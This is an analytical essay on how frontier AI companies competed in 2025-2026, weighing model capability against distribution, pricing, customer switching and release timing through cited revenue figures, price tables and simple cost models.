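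Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 model sent OpenAI into a "Code Red" that December. This alarm suggests that OpenAI did not think its large user base was enough protection against an impressive rival model. But Google can also promote Gemini through products that people already use, so OpenAI may have feared Google's distribution as much as its model.

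In September 2026 Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether having such a popular consumer product had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, by distracting it and using up its chips while businesses were turning to agents. Brockman said there was some truth to the view that OpenAI had been late. He called the billion users an investment that would pay off as people moved from chatting to handing over tasks. On his account, the value of those users depends partly on better models.

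### Microsoft's attempt to stay second

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company choosing not to lead, at least for a while. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said that building models "three or six months behind" the frontier was cheaper and let the company concentrate on specific uses. He called the approach "off-frontier" and said the strategy was to play "a very tight second", according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (2025). This is the follower's position in Shaked and Sutton's model of product quality.

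Even in second place, though, Microsoft could give its customers frontier capability, because its assistant, Copilot, ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft also had little choice about coming second. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the computing power it could use for training, until the two companies revised the terms in late 2025.

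Once Microsoft was free to compete, Suleyman changed his position. "We must deliver the absolute frontier," he said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). He also denied that models are commodities, arguing that they differ in the quality of their training data. In June he told Semafor that benchmark performance and real-world adoption are directly correlated, at least for the top labs. He was promoting new models at the time, and the correlation would also appear if popular companies had more money for research.

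Microsoft had a commercial reason to build its own models, because it was buying a crucial input from a company it had listed as a competitor since 2024. Suleyman said in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) that Microsoft had to be "truly self-sufficient" in AI. But he had already called long-term self-sufficiency "mission-critical" in 2025, while defending the plan to stay behind the frontier. A company can be self-sufficient with models that are six months old, so this motive doesn't explain why he now wants to build frontier models.

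Microsoft wants to lead on capability but has not managed to. Suleyman said in June 2026 that the company was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months earlier. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed Microsoft's first reasoning model roughly level with the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, based on published benchmarks.

Microsoft's sales pitch remains largely about cost. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), a November announcement, claims that the company's coding model MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. These are Microsoft's own figures, and a small difference in score can matter. If Opus solves 75 of 100 tasks and MAI Code 2 solves 72, the three extra tasks that Opus solves may be the ones a customer would pay most for. Even so, Microsoft evidently expects many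 programmers to accept slightly lower performance for a much lower price. Suleyman combines cost and capability in his claim that Microsoft can be the lowest-cost company on the frontier.

### Selling to businesses and installing the technology

OpenAI has reorganised around higher-paying customers. Businesses supplied about 20% of its revenue in 2024 and 40% in April 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, expected the share to reach half by the end of the year. OpenAI has also hired Denise Dresser, the head of the workplace messaging company Slack, as its first chief revenue officer and dropped its video generator, Sora.

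Friar explained the decision to drop Sora by saying, "We need to make sure that our new model that's coming has enough compute." OpenAI described that model as its smartest yet and intended it for professional work. In this decision at least, the turn to business customers meant giving up a product for the sake of a more capable model, even though it looks like a research laboratory turning into a software vendor.

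The deployment ventures are better evidence for the skeptics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from investors including TPG, Bain Capital, Brookfield and Goldman Sachs. The venture's engineers work inside client companies, where they redesign how people work and build AI systems to fit, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Anthropic announced a similar venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs for mid-sized companies without their own AI specialists.

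Both ventures address a problem that better benchmark scores may not solve. Many companies have stalled after starting AI trials because they couldn't connect the technology to old software, scattered databases and tightly regulated procedures. A person familiar with Anthropic's venture, called Ode, told Mint that more than half of the clients whose processes it helped redesign had raised their profits by at least $10 million. These early results sound good, but they come from an interested party. Anthropic set up another consulting business with the private-equity firm Hg in October 2026, this time for Europe.

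Installing an AI system in a company can also make that customer harder to lose. Narayanan and Kapur discuss Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and which they consider perhaps the first major release designed to work like a colleague. An AI system that works with every team in a company picks up unwritten knowledge, such as who approves what and which rules people ignore. Unless the supplier makes that knowledge portable, the company would lose it by switching. A supplier of such "digital workers" could also compete for the money businesses spend on wages, which far exceeds their spending on information technology. Narayanan and Kapur call this the most speculative part of their argument and expect businesses to resist it.

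However, better models may make some integration work unnecessary. Brockman told Stratechery that for two years AI systems could use a program only if someone had written a connector for it. OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, can operate ordinary programs through the screen, which he described as "almost this universal connector". He also said that some instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written for earlier models made Astra perform worse. Brockman was promoting the model, but if he is right, a company that invested heavily in connectors and instructions could lose part of its advantage to a more capable rival. He acknowledged that permissions, monitoring and staff training would still need work.

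OpenAI and Anthropic also enter this business without the customer relationships that older software companies have. Narayanan and Kapur warn that both will have to compete with Microsoft, which already sells to most of the same customers. A newcomer has to give those customers a reason to buy from it, and a better model is the obvious one. Dresser wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's focus on coding "gave them an early wedge".

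### What the companies' fortunes suggest

If distribution decided everything, the companies with the most users would be pulling ahead. Their positions in 2026 were more mixed.

| Company | Models | Distribution | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At the frontier, strongest in coding | Little consumer reach | Ahead of OpenAI in expected revenue |
| OpenAI | At the frontier across many uses | 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | Growing quickly, but has lost its revenue lead |
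| Google | At the frontier | Existing consumer products and a cloud business | Gemini has gained ground among consumers |
| Meta | Off the frontier in February | Its social networks | Meta AI was gaining consumers in February |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models, and its own further behind | Windows, Office and GitHub | Has lost its early lead in AI assistants |
| Amazon | No competitive frontier model in February | A cloud business | Receives a share of Anthropic's cloud sales |

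Meta is the best example for those who think distribution decides the competition. People in the technology industry dismissed its Llama 4 model as a fiasco, yet Evans reports rapid gains for Meta AI and attributes them largely to Meta's distribution. Amazon shows that a company can also earn money from frontier AI without a frontier model of its own, as long as it controls a way to reach customers.

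Anthropic shows that an AI company does not need wide consumer distribution to overtake a rival in revenue. OpenAI had by far the larger audience, and its 2025 revenue of $13 billion was nearly three times Anthropic's. For 2026, Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to be $53 billion, while OpenAI expects its own to be $35 billion, according to Mint. The figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI excludes the share it pays to its cloud partners. Goldman is also the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale.

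It is harder to tell whether Anthropic won with a better model or a better product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Big Technology (2025) that most of its revenue in mid-2025 came from companies that put its models into their own products. Those customers were buying the model itself. Much of the later growth came through Claude Code, which Narayanan and Kapur count as a product because customers can't switch from it as easily as they can switch models. Mint suggests that Anthropic's lead on long tasks may come from a research programme that specialises in code and in working with other software. A specialised model and a tool built around it improve together, so sales figures alone aren't enough to separate their contributions. A more informative test would be whether programmers stay with Claude Code when OpenAI's Codex has the stronger model.

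Microsoft's experience is the hardest to explain by either capability or distribution. It had early access to OpenAI's models, and its software was on most office computers, but Semafor judges that the best AI products came from elsewhere: ChatGPT for consumers, Claude for coding and Cursor for developers. A weak model is unlikely to be why Copilot lost its lead, since it had access to frontier models. Product quality seems a better explanation. Cursor's success also supports this, because it won over developers with a coding tool that relied on other companies' models.

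### Research and the product roadmap

Evans reports that the people in charge of products at AI companies have very little say in what the companies build, though one would expect them to have a large say if customers' needs decided how the companies compete. He quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, saying that two research leaders set the long-term direction. After months of work, she says, a researcher comes to her with something new and asks how she will use it in ChatGPT or in the products for businesses. Evans notes that Mike Krieger and Kevin Weil, who have also led products at AI labs, made similar points in 2025. He contrasts this approach with Steve Jobs's advice to start with the customer's experience and work backwards to the technology.

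Evans presents this as a weakness in OpenAI's strategy, but it is also evidence against describing AI companies as ordinary technology firms. If product managers are asked to find uses for whatever research delivers, the company is not spending its research money mainly on what customers have requested. Letting researchers set the direction is still different from competing for rank, because they may choose a problem they find important or think they can solve, whether or not a rival is ahead.

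Commercial needs shape some technical choices. Anthropic concentrated on code, where its largest customers were. Microsoft trains its models on records of how people use its programming tools, and Suleyman wants the models to be the best in the world at using those tools in particular. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had cancelled Sora because computing was scarce and entertainment could not take priority over other work. He also said that OpenAI is trying to build "one AGI, one system" for both consumers and businesses and doesn't want separate efforts. A company with that plan can serve both groups and still put much of its research into a single general model.

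## What prices and customers' choices show

### Falling prices and the price of the best model

The price of AI text processing fell 97% in less than two years, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. The price of the best models has fallen much less. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens sent, according to Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public* (2026). Fable is Anthropic's highest tier, above Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November at $8, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Drops New Fable At 20% Discount* (2026). The price therefore fell 20% in five months, compared with the roughly 55% it would have fallen at the average rate of decline in Morningstar's data.

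If Morningstar's figure is an average over everything customers use, part of the fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models. Fradkin's data from the marketplace OpenRouter show how large that effect can be. Between January and April 2025, usage there rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day, while revenue rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Revenue per million tokens therefore fell by about half, from $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin valued all the tokens at April 2025 prices, so this fall came from usage shifting toward cheap and free models, not from price cuts.

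Measuring the price of capability requires comparing costs at the same level of capability. In Anthropic's own testing, Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting scored about the same as Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, for roughly half the cost per task. The cost of reaching that score had roughly halved in the seven weeks since Opus 5.5's release, although neither model's price per token had halved.

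Open-weight models also push down the price of older capability, because any company with enough chips can run one and sell access to it. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these models trail closed ones by only about four months, Yeni Şafak reports, so a buyer who can wait that long has many potential suppliers.

### The frontier premium in late 2026

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Those for Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are calculated from Yeni Şafak's reporting that Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September and that Kimi costs half as much as Opus 5.5. The table assumes that both figures apply equally to input and output tokens.

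| Model | Type | Date | Text sent | Text received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's top tier | Until November 2026 | 10 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's top tier | 9 November 2026 | 8 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's second tier | July 2026 | 5 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's second tier | September 2026 | about 4 | about 20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight, from Moonshot | October 2026 | about 2 | about 10 |
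| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's small model | Summer 2026, after an 80% cut | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, four times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and more than thirty times as much as Luna. The ratio to Kimi comes closest to measuring the frontier premium, which is the extra price of the best model over one that is some months behind. These ratios leave out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models, so they describe Anthropic's premium better than the whole market's.

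The price cuts of 2026 barely changed the premium within Anthropic's range. Fable cost twice as much as Opus in July, two and a half times as much after the Opus cut in September, and back to twice as much after the Fable cut in November. Both tiers had become cheaper by the same proportion, and customers who wanted the better one still had to pay double, so the cuts don't show that customers had stopped paying extra for capability.

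Undercutting has not pushed Anthropic's prices down to cost either. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 85% in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. If Anthropic halved its prices and its serving costs stayed the same, the margin would still be 70%. So customers evidently see a difference between Claude and the cheapest model that could do their work, either in capability or in the product around it. The margin also leaves plenty of room for a price war. Jung In Yun, who runs Fibonacci Asset Management, told Business Standard that prices could fall further as competition intensifies.

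### How cheap old models can reward the leader

When prices for older models collapse, a company can lose more money by falling behind its competitors, but skeptics of the capability race see the collapse as a sign that models are becoming a commodity.

The faster the price of an existing capability falls, the more a developer gains by releasing a better model. Suppose a model costs 1 per unit to serve and sells at 8 while it is the best available. Four months later, open-weight models match it and the price of that capability falls to 2. A developer that has released a better model by then can still charge 8, while one that hasn't earns a margin of 1, which is 6 less per unit. If the price had fallen only to 7, the difference would be 1.

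This only works if customers buy the replacement. If three-quarters of them are content with the old capability at 2, the developer earns the extra 6 on only a quarter of its sales, or 1.5 on average. Some customers may also settle for less because the price is low. A company that would pay 8 for the best model when the alternative costs 7 might not when the alternative costs 2. Rapidly falling prices therefore increase the extra revenue from each customer who still wants the best model, but reduce the number of those customers.

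Anthropic sees the second effect as a risk. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the company warns it could lose customers to lower-cost models and open-source alternatives, among other options.

### Paying per token and paying per finished task

A customer who wants a working program cares about the total cost of getting one. Let *p* be the price per token, *t* the number of tokens in one attempt and *q* the share of attempts that succeed. If attempts are independent and the customer retries until one succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is *pt*/*q*. A model with a higher price per token can therefore be cheaper if it uses fewer tokens or fails less often.

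Anthropic claims in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The 20% price cut explains only half of that. The cost could fall from 80% of its old level to 60% only if customers also used about a quarter fewer tokens per finished task. That saving came from a better model, though it lowers a customer's bill just as a discount would.

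The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode is more extreme. Fable costs twice as much per token but half as much per task, so it must have used about a quarter of the tokens. These are Anthropic's own figures, though, and they compare Fable with Opus at its most expensive setting. Anthropic still advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work and to use Fable only for the hardest jobs, Freedom Bunker reports.

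The benefit of paying the higher price also depends on the work. At their best reported scores, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 49.1% to 45.5% on FrontierCode, but by 41.3% to 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. Opus is slightly ahead in another ranking of knowledge work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. A customer who wants the best model for business workflows may therefore choose a different company from one who wants the best model for coding.

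For some tasks, a discount doesn't help. Anthropic said that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents needed 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. A similar team of Opus 5.5 agents had finished about a quarter of the proof after 18 hours and then almost stopped making progress. If *q* is zero, the cost of a finished task is infinite at any price per token. Most businesses don't need that proof, but they may have other tasks that only the strongest model can finish.

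If paying a person to check each attempt costs *h*, a finished task costs (*pt* + *h*)/*q*. Suppose a cheap model uses $1 of tokens per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time, while the best model uses $4 and succeeds 90% of the time. With free automatic checks, a finished task costs $1.33 on the cheap model and $4.44 on the best one. If checking an attempt costs more than $14, the best model is cheaper per finished task. A company can therefore sensibly give routine work to the cheap model and pay four times as much per attempt for work its own staff must check.

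### What developers chose in early 2025

In a preliminary study from April 2025, Fradkin examined how customers respond to new models by comparing usage of competing models on OpenRouter before and after three releases: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He used daily figures from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and kept 249 models after dropping older ones and merging duplicates.

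Customers quickly adopted Claude 3.7 and the two Gemini releases, and the initial jump levelled off within a few weeks. None took obvious share from rivals, and Claude 3.7 mainly replaced its own predecessor. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and good for its price but didn't reach the top of capability benchmarks. Customers still soon used it more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with. Their use of the other models did not visibly fall, so the cheaper model had apparently brought in new work.

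Fradkin also found multi-homing, the use of several models, in all four apps he examined. Users of the programming tools Cline and Roo Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also made substantial use of DeepSeek. Among chat apps, SillyTavern's users preferred DeepSeek and Claude, while those of Shapes Inc mostly chose cheap, fast models. But these figures combine all of an app's users, so an app could show a mix of models even if each person used only one.

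The method assumes that nothing else changed demand around the time of a release and that the release drew no new customers to OpenRouter. Both assumptions are hard to defend for a marketplace where token usage grew about fivefold in three months. If a rival's existing customers switched to the new model while new customers replaced them, the rival's usage would have looked flat.

The study does not establish how demand responds to price, because that requires a price change for an unchanged model. OpenAI made such a change in the summer of 2026, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. At the new price, customers would spend more on Luna than before only if usage rose more than fivefold. Comparing the weeks just before and after the cut would be more informative than comparing whole quarters in which both companies released new models.

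### Where businesses spent their money in 2026

Three larger samples show where businesses spent their money in 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports figures from OpenRouter and the expense-management company Ramp. Yeni Şafak reports figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers.

| Sample | What changed | Who it represents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, about 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools | Anthropic's share of spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September | Mostly AI start-ups, with some older technology companies and large enterprises |
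| Ramp, 70,000 customers | In mid-September OpenAI led in spending for the first time since December; Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of the week | Mostly fast-growing, technology-minded companies; individual developers' spending is missing |
| Vercel | Open models rose from 13% of text traffic in April to more than half in August; Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending | Software developers on one platform |

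OpenRouter's figures show the largest shift between the two leading companies. In January, businesses using OpenRouter spent three times as much on Anthropic as on OpenAI, but by September they spent roughly the same on each. Their spending on Anthropic still rose if their total spending on the two companies grew by more than about half. These businesses may also switch more readily than others, because they buy through a marketplace that makes it easy to change models.

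Judging by the companies' own revenue, the wider market seems to have moved more slowly. Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled over the same period. If Anthropic had begun the third quarter with three-quarters of the two companies' combined business, those growth rates would have reduced its share to 69%, a much smaller drop than in OpenRouter's sample. Since Anthropic more than doubled its revenue in the second quarter, a large shift before the third quarter seems unlikely.

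Ramp's data are better evidence of a close contest than of customers following a leader, because neither company's models could have improved and then worsened within a week. When two suppliers receive almost equal spending, a few large renewals could change which one is ahead.

Vercel's figures show most clearly why traffic and spending should be counted separately. Open models handled more than half of the traffic, which left Anthropic with less than half, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending and open models at most about a third. Customers must therefore have paid Anthropic, on average, almost twice as much per token as they paid everyone else, or more. The figures support both sides of the dispute, because customers moved a large share of their work to cheaper models within four months but still spent most of their money with an expensive supplier.

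Anthropic's share also differs between the samples. It received nearly two-thirds of all spending on Vercel in August, but only half of what OpenRouter's companies spent on two suppliers in September. The start of OpenAI's Astra rollout in September may explain some of the difference. More likely, the two platforms have different customers, in which case neither gives a reliable share for the whole market.

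None of the samples represents the largest buyers well. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to about $8 billion. By contrast, employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for work other than coding, according to Rijo. Anthropic's revenue could change more if two or three of its biggest customers switched suppliers than if thousands of start-ups did.

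### Do integrated customers stay?

In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argued that switching costs would protect Anthropic. It says that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, but switching costs don't fade the same way. It credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding and notes that customers have built the tool into their systems for testing and releasing software. If that is right, customers should stay even when a rival has a better model.

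The shift at OpenRouter soon afterwards counts against a strong version of this claim, although start-ups usually have fewer old systems and compliance rules than a bank does. Large customers have begun to switch as well. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, have been pushing staff to use internally developed tools. Few other companies can build their own coding agents, so the example may not apply more widely. But The Indian Express reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending fairly easily.

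Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September 2026, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Financial Express reports that more than half of the customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

In a fast-growing market, a supplier can keep nearly all its customers and still lose share to a rival. Suppose a company spends $75,000 on Anthropic and $25,000 on OpenAI, and a year later spends $675,000 on each. Its spending on Anthropic has risen ninefold, matching the 900% rate, but Anthropic's share of its spending on the two has fallen from three-quarters to half.

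### How much revenue comes from new models

Anthropic's prospectus seems to contain strong evidence that customers want the newest models. More than 80% of "last quarter's revenue" came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's summary, which doesn't identify the quarter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was filed on 26 October, which would suggest July to September. But the filing covered the company's finances only through June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), so the figure may refer to April to June.

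Growth alone could explain most of this percentage. Suppose that over the previous two quarters no existing customer changed model or spent more, and all added revenue came from new models. Anthropic's revenue was about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, judging by its reported annual and nine-month figures, and $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. New models would then have supplied 82% of second-quarter revenue. The same calculation for the third quarter, starting from the $4.7 billion that Understanding AI gives for first-quarter revenue, yields 72%.

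Anthropic told investors that new releases drive usage and revenue, and it may well be right. Some customers surely came because the latest Claude could do work that earlier models couldn't. But a high share of revenue from recent products is weak evidence for this, because a company whose sales grow almost sixfold in six months will earn most of its revenue from recent products whether the growth comes from better models, more salespeople or a general rush to buy coding agents.

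Default settings can raise the percentage further. When a subscription or a coding tool switches its users to a new version, their payments count as revenue from a new model even if none of them asked to switch. Retiring an old model has the same effect because its users have to move. A company that replaced every model every five months and promptly retired the old ones would earn all its revenue from models under six months old, even if the new ones were no better.

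The percentage also compares Anthropic's new models only with its own old ones. It rises when customers move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic has taken no business from a rival. To learn whether customers pay for the improvement, it would help to know how many choose the new model while the old one is still sold at a lower price.

### Did OpenAI gain on price or on quality?

OpenAI's recovery is the best natural experiment in 2026 on what customers respond to, although several things changed at once. Many founders and analysts trace the recovery to June, when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, designed for cost efficiency. Shortly afterwards, it cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Peter Walker of OpenRouter told Hindustan Times that these models served a part of the market for which Anthropic had no real equivalent.

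David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool (and is not the Wharton professor quoted on Anthropic's share sale), was the one customer who gave price as his main reason. He wants "the cheapest models" because they are better for his business. Retool used to switch between the two suppliers and now mostly uses OpenAI, which he estimates costs about 20% less. David Zhu, chief executive of the sales-software start-up Reevo, also mentioned cost, and said he wanted to depend less on any one supplier.

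Mowshowitz, by contrast, attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter to model quality. In Mowshowitz's view, customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, so Astra can't account for customers who left Anthropic during the summer. But dissatisfaction with Opus could have driven them away, especially if the GPT-5.6 models were good enough for their work.

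Some customers chose models for reasons other than price or capability. Claude Code had frequent outages in the spring because Anthropic was short of computing power. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping users' data for 30 days, which it said was for trust and safety. Retool had promised its own customers that it would delete all data, so it never used Fable, even though Fable was a more capable model. Anthropic has since given some customers control over the stored data.

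Other explanations concern Anthropic's slower growth more than OpenAI's gain. Companies have been limiting their engineers' spending on tokens, after it was fashionable earlier in the year to use as many as possible. Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation, which would mean that many programmers have reached a sufficiency level, at least for what current agents can do. Anthropic also cut back sales to developers who use Claude's outputs for distillation, which had supplied 5–7% of its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. If distillation supplied 6% of second-quarter revenue and then stopped completely, the rest of the business grew by 56%, compared with 47% for the whole company. That is still far below the second quarter's growth of about 145%.

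A price cut by itself makes it harder for a company to gain a share of spending. When Luna's price fell by 80%, a customer who sent the same amount of text paid OpenAI a fifth as much. OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled despite its discounts, so usage must have more than doubled. If customers paid 20% less per token on average, they would have used two and a half times as many tokens. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose tenfold between early August and late October.

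So the discounts probably brought in that much work only because Luna and Terra were good enough for customers to trust them with it. A breakdown of OpenAI's new revenue by model would help show how much capability mattered. If most of the revenue came from Luna and Terra, OpenAI was gaining customers who wanted adequate models at low prices. If most came from Sol and later Astra, capability played a larger part.

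### How much spending follows the lead

These figures are relevant to *f*, the share of spending that goes to whichever company has the better model, but none of them measures it. Anthropic's two-thirds of spending on Vercel includes spending by customers who would stay even if OpenAI had the better model. The quarter of spending that moved between providers in OpenRouter's sample includes spending by companies like Retool, which left for lower prices. Measuring *f* would require the lead to change while prices and contract terms stayed the same, which did not happen, even approximately, in 2026.

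The evidence does make extreme values of *f* unlikely. If *f* were close to 1, developers would not send half of their traffic to open models and a third of their spending to suppliers other than Anthropic, unless they disagreed about which model was best. If *f* were close to zero, it would be hard to explain why customers keep paying several times the price of an open-weight model for Claude. Habit and integration explain some of that, but less of it for a start-up like the video-game company ReadyM. Its co-founder prefers Fable 5.1 because the company often needs the most advanced model, though even he hoped to ask Anthropic's engineers how to reduce the cost.

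Companies may still race on capability even if only a moderate share of spending, *f*, comes from customers who insist on the best model. The share needed to pay for another round of research falls as the market grows, provided research costs rise more slowly than the market. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. In a market growing at that rate, these customers' share of spending can fall while the amount they spend keeps rising.

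Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to have an impressive fourth quarter because he considers Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. Opus 5.5 is also cheaper than its predecessor, so strong sales could again be due to either quality or price. Fable's share of Anthropic's revenue would be better evidence of which matters to customers, because Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus, Anthropic itself recommends Opus for most work, and customers can buy both from Anthropic on similar terms.

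## What release decisions show

When an AI company releases a model, it chooses the date, who gets access, which versions to sell and what to hold back. These choices reflect what the company thinks customers and investors will reward. They are a poorer guide to how capable its best model is, because a company can use a model long before selling it. OpenAI says its staff had GPT-6 Astra for weeks before its September 2026 launch.

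A better model can help a company's researchers as soon as they have it, but it earns nothing until customers can buy it. A company that holds back a finished model therefore loses sales without necessarily slowing its research, whereas a pause in training delays both. A company that mainly wants to be first to automate AI research should find it much easier to postpone a release than to stop training.

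Rivalry is only one possible reason for these decisions. A company may also restrict a model because it is dangerous, or because there aren't enough chips to serve everyone who wants it.

### Launches on the same day

IBM reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other in February 2026. According to ForkLog, the two companies had scheduled their launches for the same time until Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier.

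Neither model improved in those 15 minutes, and neither safety testing nor a chip shortage explains so small a change. If the best model commands a premium, a company has a reason to release its model as soon as it is ready, but 15 minutes makes no difference to that premium. Anthropic could gain only attention, and getting into the news before a rival is useful in almost any market.

Some shared dates may also be coincidences. If two companies each made 25 notable announcements a year, spread at random over 250 working days, they would share a day two or three times a year. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind a few hours after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-Rosalind is a specialised model for drug discovery and other life sciences, so few customers would have been choosing between the two.

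In February, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 with "agent teams", in which several Claude agents divide up a large engineering task, and OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage agents. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, said that "the real progress has been on the tooling" and that the models were only incrementally better. IBM sells such tools and has a partnership with Anthropic, so it has an interest in that view. Still, both companies evidently thought that businesses wanted tools for using the models as well as the models themselves.

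The timing of the November releases may have had more to do with investors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before it announced a price range for its shares, according to Observer. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came just before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI had also needed time to fix the problems that made it scrap the previous version, so it may simply have released Astra as soon as it could.

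### The "code red" memo

OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The delays may have freed chips as well as staff, and no safety concern seems to have been involved.

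The improvements Altman asked for were mostly ordinary product work. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists personalisation, speed, reliability and handling a wider range of questions. Even someone who already finds ChatGPT intelligent enough would welcome the first three. But Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Fortune (2025) that a big part of the effort concerned "the rate at which we see improvement in focus areas within the models". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reports that OpenAI also planned a new flagship reasoning model. Altman was apparently responding to a stronger rival model by improving both ChatGPT and OpenAI's own models.

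Postponing advertising is only weak evidence for the capability view, because OpenAI gave up little of the revenue it was counting on. It began showing advertisements in February 2026, according to Mint, about two months after the memo. Even if the advertising business had immediately reached the $1 billion a year that it was bringing in by August, a two-month delay would have cost about $170 million, or 1.3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A company interested only in revenue would have accepted the delay if it expected to lose slightly more than that to Google without it.

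### Strong models for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected customers, citing the model's apparent ability to surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other customers could buy Opus 4.7, which Anthropic described as its most powerful "generally available" model. In June, Claude Fable 5 became the first Mythos-class model on general sale.

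Anthropic kept Mythos, its better model, off general sale for two months, which is a long time if only the best model wins customers. However, it had publicized Mythos's capabilities, so it could gain a reputation for leading before most customers could use the model. OpenAI also had a reason to respond before it lost many sales, and the Associated Press described OpenAI's next model as part of its answer to Mythos.

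A shortage of chips may also have played a part. According to the AI critic Ed Zitron, quoted by WTOP, some heavy users had to wait hours to use Claude that spring because of Anthropic's usage limits. Releasing a large new model to the public would have made such a shortage worse.

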